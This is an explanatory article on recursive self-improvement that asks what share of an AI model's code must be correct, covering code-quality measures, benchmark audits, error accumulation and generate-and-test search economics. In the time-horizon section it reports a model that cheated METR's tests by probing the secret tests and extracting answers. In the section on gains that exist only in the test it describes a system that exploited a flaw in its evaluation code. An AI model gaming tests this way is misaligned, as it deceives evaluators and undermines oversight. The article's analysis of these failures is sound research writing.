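# Does an AI model need to write mostly correct code to speed up its own development?

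## What is the claimed link between correct code and self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps make a better AI system, which then helps make an even better one. The idea dates to the 1950s, when nobody knew how to build such machines. It became a practical question when language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, began to write working computer programs, since programming is a large part of making an AI system. Some people therefore argue that once a large enough fraction of the code a model generates is usable, the model can improve its own code and training, and each improvement then helps produce the next. Code is "usable" here if it does its intended job and whoever checks it decides to keep it. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026), who doubts that recursive self-improvement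 will work as claimed, links the current interest in it to the growing ability of AI systems to produce code without human supervision.

### What there is to improve

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. A separate program, the training code, produces the weights by repeatedly feeding text to the model, measuring the error in its predictions, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error. The scaffold is an ordinary program that gives the finished model prompts, tools, tests and repeated attempts. When a coding assistant runs a program, gets an error message and tries again, the scaffold runs the program and passes the message back to the model.

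Code that a model writes can therefore enter an AI system at two points, the scaffold and the training code. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) treats a self-improving system as a pair, S = (W, C), with frozen weights W and a changeable scaffold C. In its example, an agent writes a script that isolates tests from one another and reuses it in later rounds. The agent can then check patches that it could not check before, though the model is the same. The paper's mathematics assumes that the weights set an eventual ceiling on what any scaffold can achieve. A change to the training code leads to new weights, and so to a new model, but only after someone pays for a training run.

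Whether a better scaffold counts as self-improvement is disputed. One commenter on *It's not that hard to build recursively self-improving AI* objected that a prompt is not part of the model, so improving it does not improve the "self" and is more like practising a skill. Another wanted to reserve "recursive" for cases in which a system gets better at improving itself. A third described the classic case as a model that acts as an AI researcher and works on better learning algorithms.

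*When AI builds itself*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Most of the engineering is programming, including writing the programs that collect and clean data and those that score the finished model. Research also involves code, because testing a new design usually means changing the training code and running it. However, choosing an experiment is not a coding task, and running it also requires chips and electricity.

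### The claim, premise by premise

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. AI development consists largely of writing, running and correcting code.
2. A language model can write code of this kind.
3. Above some usable fraction, the help from the good code outweighs the cost of the errors.
4. Developers use that help to build a better model, which writes better code, and the cycle starts again from a higher level.

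By 2026 there is little reason to doubt that models can write the code. Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure is an AI code share, the percentage of an organisation's new or merged code that AI wrote, and is easy to mistake for an accuracy rate. Merged code has already passed checks, and the figure excludes attempts that engineers discarded, so a model that failed nine times out of ten could in principle reach the same share.

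The argument depends mainly on what fraction of the generated code is usable, which the premise doesn't specify, and on a verifier, which the premise omits. The verifier is the test, measurement or person that separates good code from bad. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a generated change is an improvement only relative to some criterion, which must stay meaningful while the system changes. The verifier has to apply that criterion. If it does so reliably and with little effort, bad code wastes little time. If a senior engineer has to spend an afternoon on each candidate, even a fairly accurate model may create more work than it saves.

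The last step, from better help to a better model, also has a gap. Salvaggio grants that models have become much better at code. He says this is because companies train them by reinforcement on tasks, such as coding, whose answers a program can check automatically. But he thinks this doesn't show that the models are advancing in the other ways their own improvement would require.

People who accept the argument draw different conclusions from it. The mildest is that AI development goes faster with the model than without it. A more demanding one is that the model helps its developers only if it gets more than half of its code right. The most ambitious is that the improvements become self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if outside inputs such as money, staff and chips do not grow. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines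 a strict case, in which the stock of hardware stays fixed and better software alone keeps speeding up progress.

A model can save time even if most of its code is wrong. Suppose that its code fails four times in five, but that spotting a failure takes a minute and writing the code by hand takes an hour. Conversely, a model that never makes a programming mistake might still run out of improvements, for a reason that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, explained with a nuclear reactor in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction grows by itself if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1. For AI, the corresponding number is the amount of further improvement that one improvement brings when developers reinvest it. If each gain leads to another half its size, the total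 approaches twice the first gain (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). Flawless code does not guarantee a k above 1, because each further gain may be harder to find than the last.

A similar distinction appears in press coverage of Anthropic's 80% figure. Der Spiegel (2026) reported that the company's developers must still check the generated code line by line, because the model too often invents something that does not work. One interviewee concluded that generating code this way was real progress for individual developers but not yet genuine recursive self-improvement.

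### From ultraintelligent machines to autocomplete

The original argument mentions neither code nor error rates. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, wrote in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that once a machine is "good enough" people can put it to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" will then occur. He did not specify how good until *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). In a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. In the paper's abstract, Good guessed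 that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones.

Yudkowsky thought Good's condition sufficient but far stronger than necessary. His reasoning is an early form of the case for error-prone code models. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or understanding, by trying what a naive estimate puts at 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. Human engineers try far fewer designs but choose them far better. An AI could fall between the two, making less intelligent changes than a computer scientist would but many more of them, and using each success at once in the search for the next. Yudkowsky did not claim that this must work. Small, half-intelligent changes might never add up to an intelligence explosion, just as running an optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs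 faster) on itself repeatedly does not produce one. His middle estimate was that an intelligence explosion would take much more than a better compiler but significantly less than a very fast John von Neumann.

In 2021, OpenAI introduced Codex, a language model for programming, and GitHub put it into Copilot, a tool that suggests the next lines while a programmer types. The freely available models of the time were poor at programming. One passed nearly 20% of the test cases for beginners' problems when it had five attempts at each problem. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, asked in a forum comment what such unreliable tools could change, and gave opposite answers for two kinds of work.

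Most professional programming, he said, is maintaining and debugging existing systems, where the difficulties are a long tail of subtle bugs, interactions between systems, faulty assumptions and shifting business requirements. A model that is right 99% of the time may still not be good enough to replace people at this work, even if it saves them a few minutes of looking things up. As long as a person has to review the work and step in, that person's time limits the speed-up of the whole process (Amdahl's law). He compared the benefit to learning to type very fast, and predicted that Codex would not make programmers even ten times as productive. He also did not expect usefulness to rise smoothly with accuracy. Nobody wants a voice-transcription system with 10% errors, but at 5% it might suddenly be worth having. On his own website, he and a collaborator built the pop-up previews of Wikipedia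 articles in eight completely different ways, the last very similar to the first. The programming was easy, but working out what the pop-ups should do took a very long time.

Training code seemed different to him. A neural network's complexity is in its weights, and the algorithm that produces them can be very short. A complete image-recognition network can take a few hundred lines, and a GPT-style model a few dozen if the programmer uses standard libraries. Several breakthroughs also required very little code. The shortcut connection that made networks of more than ten layers work takes one to three lines. Setting better starting values for the weights takes one line, as does switching to a simpler function for each artificial neuron.

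Under this argument, an unreliable model can still help, provided that somebody tests its suggestions. There are astronomically many possible programs of a few hundred lines. Earlier search systems such as AutoML-Zero, which evolved learning algorithms by mutation and selection, were hugely inefficient, mostly because they had no built-in knowledge of how to form a valid program. A language model learns this from existing code. It can rank candidate changes by plausibility, experiments can test those near the top, and the results can guide the next round, until the last handful of key lines is right. Most candidates may be worthless, as long as the model ranks a good one high enough to be tested. Branwen concluded that a code model could be almost useless for fixing bugs in commercial software and still bring enormous gains in rewriting a core learning algorithm. In that case, the model's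 usefulness to the software industry would give no warning of those gains.

The comment is still the best statement of why "mostly correct" might be the wrong requirement, but its pessimism about maintenance now looks too strong, at least for models much later than Codex. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude delivered over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. (This is a company's description of its own product.) The comment's claim about learning algorithms is harder to judge. The length of a one-line change doesn't show how many wrong lines would be tried before finding it. Testing each candidate also takes a training run, and a result from a small run may not hold in a large one. Anthropic acknowledges that the result of a research project its agents carried out in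 2026 did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

*The Codex Skeptic FAQ*, from the same year, makes a much more gradual argument. It says that programmers who see no path from Codex to full automation are thinking linearly. Code models already make the engineers who build them slightly more productive, for instance when they work with an unfamiliar programming interface, and those engineers then build a better code model slightly sooner. This requires no particular level of accuracy, as long as the tool speeds up some routine work. The FAQ dismisses complaints about silly mistakes by saying that they are trivial to fix, but somebody must first notice them. One commenter made a more basic objection, that better nootropics (drugs meant to sharpen thinking) would also make programmers more productive, yet nobody would say that they bring full automation closer in any interesting sense.

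A year later, the same writer put numbers on the loop in *Why Copilot Accelerates Timelines*. If Copilot correctly completes 1% of all lines, developers become about 1% more productive (ignoring that these are the easiest lines), so the next version arrives 1.01 times faster and completes 2%, and so on. A commenter pointed out that this assumes each version takes less than 1.01 times as much effort to develop as the last. Most programming has diminishing returns, and if the required effort grows faster than productivity, the process slows down even though every version of Copilot helps. Another commenter saw Copilot as evidence against any critical threshold, because it already helped people advance AI despite being well below human level. The reply was that the threshold might still lie ahead. These two views are compatible if the first is about net help and the second is about improvement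 that sustains itself.

### Is there a number?

There is no agreed figure for the "sufficient fraction" in this claim. The closest thing to a majority threshold is in *Why Copilot Accelerates Timelines*, which gives as one example of meaningful help a model that suggests a trick from the research literature that solves the problem more than 50% of the time. That figure is an illustration, not a derived result, and it concerns research advice rather than code. In the same post, the feedback loop needs only 1% of lines to begin. Branwen wrote that 99% might be too low for maintenance, but he set no minimum for the search through learning algorithms.

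Other figures and thresholds in the debate do not measure how much of a model's code is correct. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gives a probability above 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) formally proposes a threshold, conjecturing that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if its first self-improving program has a particular introspective structure that lets it simulate and modify its own source code. This condition concerns how the program is organised, not its error rate.

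## What is counted as correct or usable code?

A statement such as "20% of the model's code is correct" means little without knowing what the 20% is a share of and who or what judged it. It could be a share of lines, attempts at a task or finished changes, judged by an automatic test or by a person responsible for the project. People in this debate use at least five measures, and one model can score anywhere from 10% to 98% for the same piece of work, depending on the measure.

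### One task, five scores

Suppose a developer asks a model to change a training program so that a run can resume after a crash. The model makes ten separate attempts of 50 lines each. Eight of them contain one wrong line, which makes the resumed run go back to the start of its data. The tests interrupt a short run, resume it and compare the result with that of an uninterrupted run, so these eight attempts fail and two pass. One of the passing attempts repeats a file-saving function that the project already has, so the maintainer, who decides what goes into the project's official code, rejects it. She merges the other (adds it to the official code) and writes ten lines of extra tests herself.

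| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct lines | Generated lines without an error | 492 of 500, or 98% |
| Pass rate (pass@1) | Single attempts that pass the tests | 2 of 10, or 20% |
| pass@10 | Chance that at least one of ten attempts passes | About 89% |
| Merge rate | Attempts that the maintainer would merge | 1 of 10, or 10% |
| AI code share | Merged lines that the model wrote | 50 of 60, or 83% |

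Counting correct lines overstates how well the model codes, since one wrong line can make 49 correct ones unusable. The count also ignores missing lines. If the model had left out the line that restores the program's place in the data, every line it wrote would have been correct, but the program would still have failed.

If each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.2 and k = 10, this gives the pass@10 figure of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

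Real attempts are less independent than this. METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI systems, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Only on the remaining third did the result vary from run to run. If every task had offered an even chance, ten attempts at each would have solved 99.9% of them. With a third out of reach, repetition could bring the total to about two thirds. (METR normally makes six runs per task, so a much larger number of attempts might still crack some of the tasks that always failed.)

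Which of these numbers matters depends on the work. If a program can test candidates with little compute, as in the search for better learning algorithms that Branwen described, pass@k matters most and a low pass rate may do no harm. If a person must read each attempt, the pass rate and the merge rate matter more. The merge rate comes closest to the share of usable code, though it excludes attempts that a single correction would make usable.

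AI code share is very weak evidence of correctness. It leaves out discarded attempts, so in the example it would still be 83% if the model had needed a hundred attempts to produce the one that the maintainer merged. If she had instead taken a failed attempt and corrected its one wrong line, the model would have written 49 of the 60 merged lines, or 82%, even though none of its attempts had passed the tests. Worse code can even raise the share. If the model had used 100 lines to do the work of 50, its share would have risen to 91%.

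### When the tests are wrong

A pass rate is also only as reliable as the tests behind it, and the best-known coding benchmarks have turned out to be faulty. SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, takes its problems from bugs and requests that developers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix. Its change must make certain failing tests pass without breaking those that already passed, and the model never sees these tests. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

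OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of those 500 problems, which the company picked because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool take account of Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't mention, for instance because the original fix had dealt with three bugs and the description covered only one.

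OpenAI audited only problems that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the share of flawed problems lower, at 5% to 10%.

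Strict tests make models look worse than they are, but OpenAI also found that memorization makes them look better. The problems and their solutions are public, and models train on public code. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of a problem or its original fix from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them referred to a parameter that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention.

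OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automated filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher then made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers also reviewed the 286 tasks, five to each task, and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

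Some of the faults favoured the models. The engineers' most common complaint, which applied to 9.4% of the benchmark, was that the tests checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. If at least 27.4% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3% of all tasks, then at least 7.7% of all tasks are both broken and passed, and those passes are weak evidence that the solutions are correct.

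### What maintainers would merge

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three real projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written code that had passed the tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 problems, produced by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and did not tell the maintainers which changes were AI-written.

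The maintainers accepted only 68% of these human changes, so a good deal of the rejection reflected taste or chance. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% merge rate scored 50%. Even after this correction, the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the pass rate, compared with 35 points without it. The maintainers would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

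The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes ranged from poor style to damage elsewhere in the project and failure to fix the reported problem at all. For a company that wants to speed up its own work, some of these problems matter much more than others, since a style problem may take minutes to correct. A merge rate doesn't show these differences. It hardly moved between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, even though many changes that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality.

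The study's conditions put the models at a disadvantage in some ways. They had one attempt and could not respond to comments, as a human contributor would, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. But METR also made the test easier by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to supply. The study includes no model from 2026. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly than pass rates, but the difference was not statistically significant among models that were the best available when released.

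One of METR's checks seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but both results can be right. Maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid solution for only one problem. OpenAI found overly strict tests in more than a third of the problems it examined. But OpenAI had deliberately chosen hard problems, and METR's sample was small and not random.

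In an earlier comparison, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. METR reports that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

### How errors add up over many steps

Larger tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. Suppose that a task takes 100 steps, that each step succeeds independently with the same probability, and that a single failure ruins the result. A model with a 99% chance of getting each step right then has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of completing the task. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported a similar pattern in practice, where agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skills that single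 steps required.

A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again, so a wrong step need not ruin the task. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but fixes nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of its steps leave lasting damage. Its chance of completing 100 steps then rises from 37% to about 90%, even though it makes mistakes just as often. But an early misunderstanding can make all the later work wrong.

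How much repair helps depends on which mistakes the agent can detect. A misspelt name stops the program at once. But if a training run goes back to the start of its data when it is resumed, there is no error message, and the mistake may go unnoticed without a suitable test.

OpenAI's internal figures suggest that real success rates fall more slowly than the simple model predicts. If a task twice as long had twice as many independent steps, doubling the length would square the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Squaring that gives 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but OpenAI's estimate was 35%. Repair could explain the difference, but so could a mixture of tasks, some of which the agents find easy at any length. These figures aren't enough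 to tell the two explanations apart.

### Time horizons and the choice of success rate

METR combines task length and reliability in one number, the time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each model, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success on a task from the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. The model is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

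The choice of 50% makes a large difference. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A developer who could accept at most one failure in five would have had to give it tasks less than a tenth as long. If errors had occurred at a constant rate and were never repaired, the 80% horizon would have been about an hour and a half. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. It expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

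Long horizons are uncertain even at a 50% success rate, because few tasks are long enough to test them. METR's task set for Opus 4.5 had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) raised the number to 31 in January 2026. Two months later, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

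The result of METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on what METR counted as a success. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Cheating meant exploiting a flaw in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in an intermediate submission to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

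METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. For the argument about self-improvement, it is sensible to count these attempts as failures, since code that passes by reading the answer does not do its intended job.

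The horizon is also shorter when people judge the code. When METR applied the same method to its mergeability study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes if success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes if it meant maintainers would merge the code. The exact values are uncertain because most SWE-bench problems are of similar length, but METR considers the large gap well established.

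### From benchmark tasks to real work

Time-horizon tasks are also less messy than most work in an AI company. METR rated how "messy" the longer tasks in its original paper were, on a scale up to 16, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

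The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark with data the companies have published about their own work. He calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. On METR's chart, the 80% horizon had reached four hours with Claude Mythos Preview early in 2026. Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Someone who knows the project well may need as little as a tenth of the time, so the same task counts as much shorter inside a company. Naam acknowledges this, but when he compares the company figures with horizons projected for the newest models, the gaps are larger than tenfold, at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

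Success rates also differ widely between kinds of work, which an average doesn't show. At OpenAI, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. These rates may be too high. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

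Some research tasks have no automatic test. METR included several of these in its November 2026 update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI systems. METR's researchers scored the proposals and considered none of them useful. Even if an evaluation runs without a programming error, it can fail to measure anything people need to know.

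## Can a model that is usually wrong still find improvements?

A model that is usually wrong can still find improvements if something other than the model can check which proposals work, and if testing them takes little enough time and compute. The usual method, generate-and-test, is older than language models. A scaffold prompts the model for a change to an existing program, runs the changed program and measures the result. It keeps the change if the result improves and discards it otherwise. It then prompts the model for another change, usually with the best programs so far in the prompt. Autoresearch, in which an agent edits the training code of a small model, uses the same loop, as do agents that rewrite their own scaffolds.

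The hit rate, the share of proposed changes that improve the program, is what matters in such a loop. It can be far below the pass rate, because code can pass every correctness test and still be no better than the code it replaced.

### What an improvement costs

Suppose each proposal has a probability p of being a real improvement, independently of the others. As with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in N proposals is then 1 − (1 − p)^N. If a model is wrong 98% of the time (p = 2%) and makes 100 proposals, its chance of finding at least one improvement is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

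At a 2% hit rate, a success takes 50 attempts on average (1/p). If generating a change costs g and testing it costs t, the expected cost of one real improvement is therefore (g + t) / p. At $1 to generate and $9 to test, that is $500. The search pays for itself if an improvement is worth more than this. For an improvement of value V, the break-even hit rate is (g + t) / V, which can lie almost anywhere, as some invented figures show:

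| Type of change | Cost of one attempt | Value of an improvement | Break-even hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faster routine, which a program can time in seconds | $1 | $10,000 | 0.01% |
| A change to training code, tested in a short run | $500 | $10,000 | 5% |
| A change to training code that only shows its effect in a long run | $6,000 | $10,000 | 60% |

Doubling the hit rate halves the resources needed to find an improvement, and so does halving the resources used per attempt. There is no threshold at a 50% hit rate. If a person has to do the testing, t is mostly that person's time.

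### Why attempts fail together

As GPT-5's results on METR's tasks showed, attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Repeated sampling, the simplest form of generate-and-test, shows how much this limits a search. The scaffold gives the model the same problem many times, without feedback, and a test picks out a correct answer if there is one. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) used up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Repetition could also be cheap. Five DeepSeek attempts at every problem cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6% of them, while one attempt at each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%.

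A much weaker model, Gemma-2B, solved 0.02% of a set of competition programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. This is a large relative gain, but with the same 0.02% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, the model would have solved about 86% of them in 10,000 attempts. Most of the problems were too hard for it. The Pythia models, which were trained on less code, solved none.

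*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a similar example from mathematics. Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded on 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, it would have a 96% chance of solving a given problem at least once in ten independent attempts. Its measured success rates on the individual problems imply an average chance of only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Mixing in a second model added 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 expected if the models' failures had been independent, because the two mostly failed on the same problems.

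A model whose proposals improve code 2% of the time on average won't necessarily find one improvement per 50 attempts on a particular program. It may propose good changes to one part of the code and none to another, and fifty proposals may all be variations on one bad idea.

### What false acceptances do

So far the test has always been right. Now suppose a search produces 10,000 changes, of which 200 are real improvements, and the test accepts 95% of the real improvements and 5% of the rest. It accepts 190 real improvements and 490 other changes, so only about 28% of the accepted changes are real improvements. If the test accepted only 0.5% of the rest, it would accept 49 of them, and about 80% of the accepted changes would be real improvements.

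Even with the laxer test, 95% of accepted changes would be real if the hit rate were 50%. A low hit rate therefore calls for a stricter test. As a rule of thumb, most accepted changes are real only if the test's false-acceptance rate is lower than the hit rate.

More attempts do not solve this problem. Iyengar derives an exact formula for the case in which the scaffold picks at random among the accepted candidates. If the test accepts a correct candidate with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, the chance of ending up with a correct one after N attempts is

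(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p).

The first factor is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, which doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that the test accepts at least one candidate, which approaches 1 as N grows. With the laxer test, the result is about 28% after 100 attempts and still 28% after a million. With the stricter test, it is about 72% after 100 attempts and levels off at 80%.

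What does help, if the errors are due to chance, is to test the accepted changes again. Here is what happens to the 10,000 changes under the laxer test if each retest is independent of the previous ones:

| Stage | Changes tested | Real improvements accepted | Others accepted | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 10,000 | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| First retest | 680 | 181 | 25 | 88% |
| Second retest | about 205 | 171 | 1 | 99% |

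The two retests add only 9% to the number of tests, because most bad changes are already gone. They also reject some real improvements, but they reject far more changes that aren't improvements.

Retesting does little if a wrong change passes for the same reason each time. Iyengar examined this using data on eight language models that judged whether answers to mathematics problems were correct. At least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Replacing a single judgement with the majority of nine made the system accept slightly more wrong answers and barely changed the final success rate. On a set of difficult science questions, the same procedure reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points. Whether extra judgements are worth the expense depends on how often the judges make the same mistake, which a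 developer has to measure.

Strict filtering can also do more harm than good. In Iyengar's data on a coding agent, filtering out patches that a model rated as probably wrong lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% when the agent had only one attempt. The filter discarded some correct patches, and the agent had no other patches to replace them.

A falsely accepted change that is merely useless does little more than clutter the program. But a harmful one can damage everything that follows, because a self-improvement loop builds on the changes it keeps. When 28% of accepted changes are real improvements, the search does more harm than good once the average false acceptance sets the program back by about 40% of what a real improvement gains.

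Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this trade-off in code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They let models attempt short Python exercises until an answer passed the benchmark's original tests, then checked the answers with a much fuller set of tests. On the original tests, weak models could appear to catch up with strong ones by trying often enough, but the fuller tests removed much of that gain. In many cases a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because too many of its passing answers were wrong. Once wrong answers carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten even if computing was free, and for some weak models it was zero.

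These were small exercises with deliberately limited tests, and all the models are now old. In a related result, Iyengar calculated what share of each model's wrong answers passed the original tests for the same exercises. That share rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, so more of its passing answers are correct, but the mistakes it does make are harder for the tests to catch. A developer who improves the model but keeps the same tests therefore can't assume they will still be strict enough.

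### Gains that exist only in the test

Chance often causes false acceptances in AI development. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the data in random order, so the same program scores slightly differently each time. To save money, developers test changes in short runs on small models, where the effect of a useful change can easily be smaller than this variation. If a loop tries 100 useless changes and keeps the one with the highest score, that change will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average by luck alone. Repeating the run with other random starting weights exposes most of these false acceptances but takes more computing.

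Overfitting is harder to remove, because repeating the test gives the same wrong result. A loop that compares thousands of candidates on the same data will favour changes that happen to suit those data. A developer can guard against this by holding back some data and using them only to test the finished program.

The measurement may also contain a mistake that the search then exploits, as when GPT-5.6 Sol extracted expected answers in METR's evaluation. In a well-known case from February 2025, Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, presented *The AI CUDA Engineer*, a system that uses language models to rewrite programs for graphics chips, and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Other programmers tried the code and found that one of the supposedly faster programs was slower than the original. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs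 avoid the correctness check. This engineering mistake doesn't show that the method can't work, but generate-and-test makes such mistakes more harmful. A few thousand attempts can turn up a loophole that ordinary programmers might never stumble on, and the program that uses it then gets the highest score.

Even a real gain on a small model may disappear on a large one, as Anthropic found with its agents' research project. If only half the gains carry over, finding each useful one takes twice as many small-model tests, plus larger runs to identify which gains carry over. Testing every candidate at full size would avoid this problem, but if only 2% of candidates are improvements, finding one would take 50 full training runs on average.

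### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the clearest example of a model using generate-and-test to improve the computing it depends on. It grew out of FunSearch, an earlier system for problems where the test could hardly be wrong. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied FunSearch to the cap set problem, among others, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The task is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each dimension, without any three lying on a line. FunSearch discarded programs that ran too long or produced invalid sets, scored the rest by the size of the set, and put high-scoring programs into the next prompts. In eight dimensions, it found a program that builds a set of 512 points, larger than any known before.

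This took about a million samples from the model. The team chose a fast model over a better but slower one, and found that the results did not depend much on the choice of model. A computer can check quickly and exactly whether three points lie on a line, so a low success rate did little harm. FunSearch worked only on problems of this kind, with tests that took at most about 20 minutes on one ordinary processor. It also rewrote only single functions of up to 20 lines.

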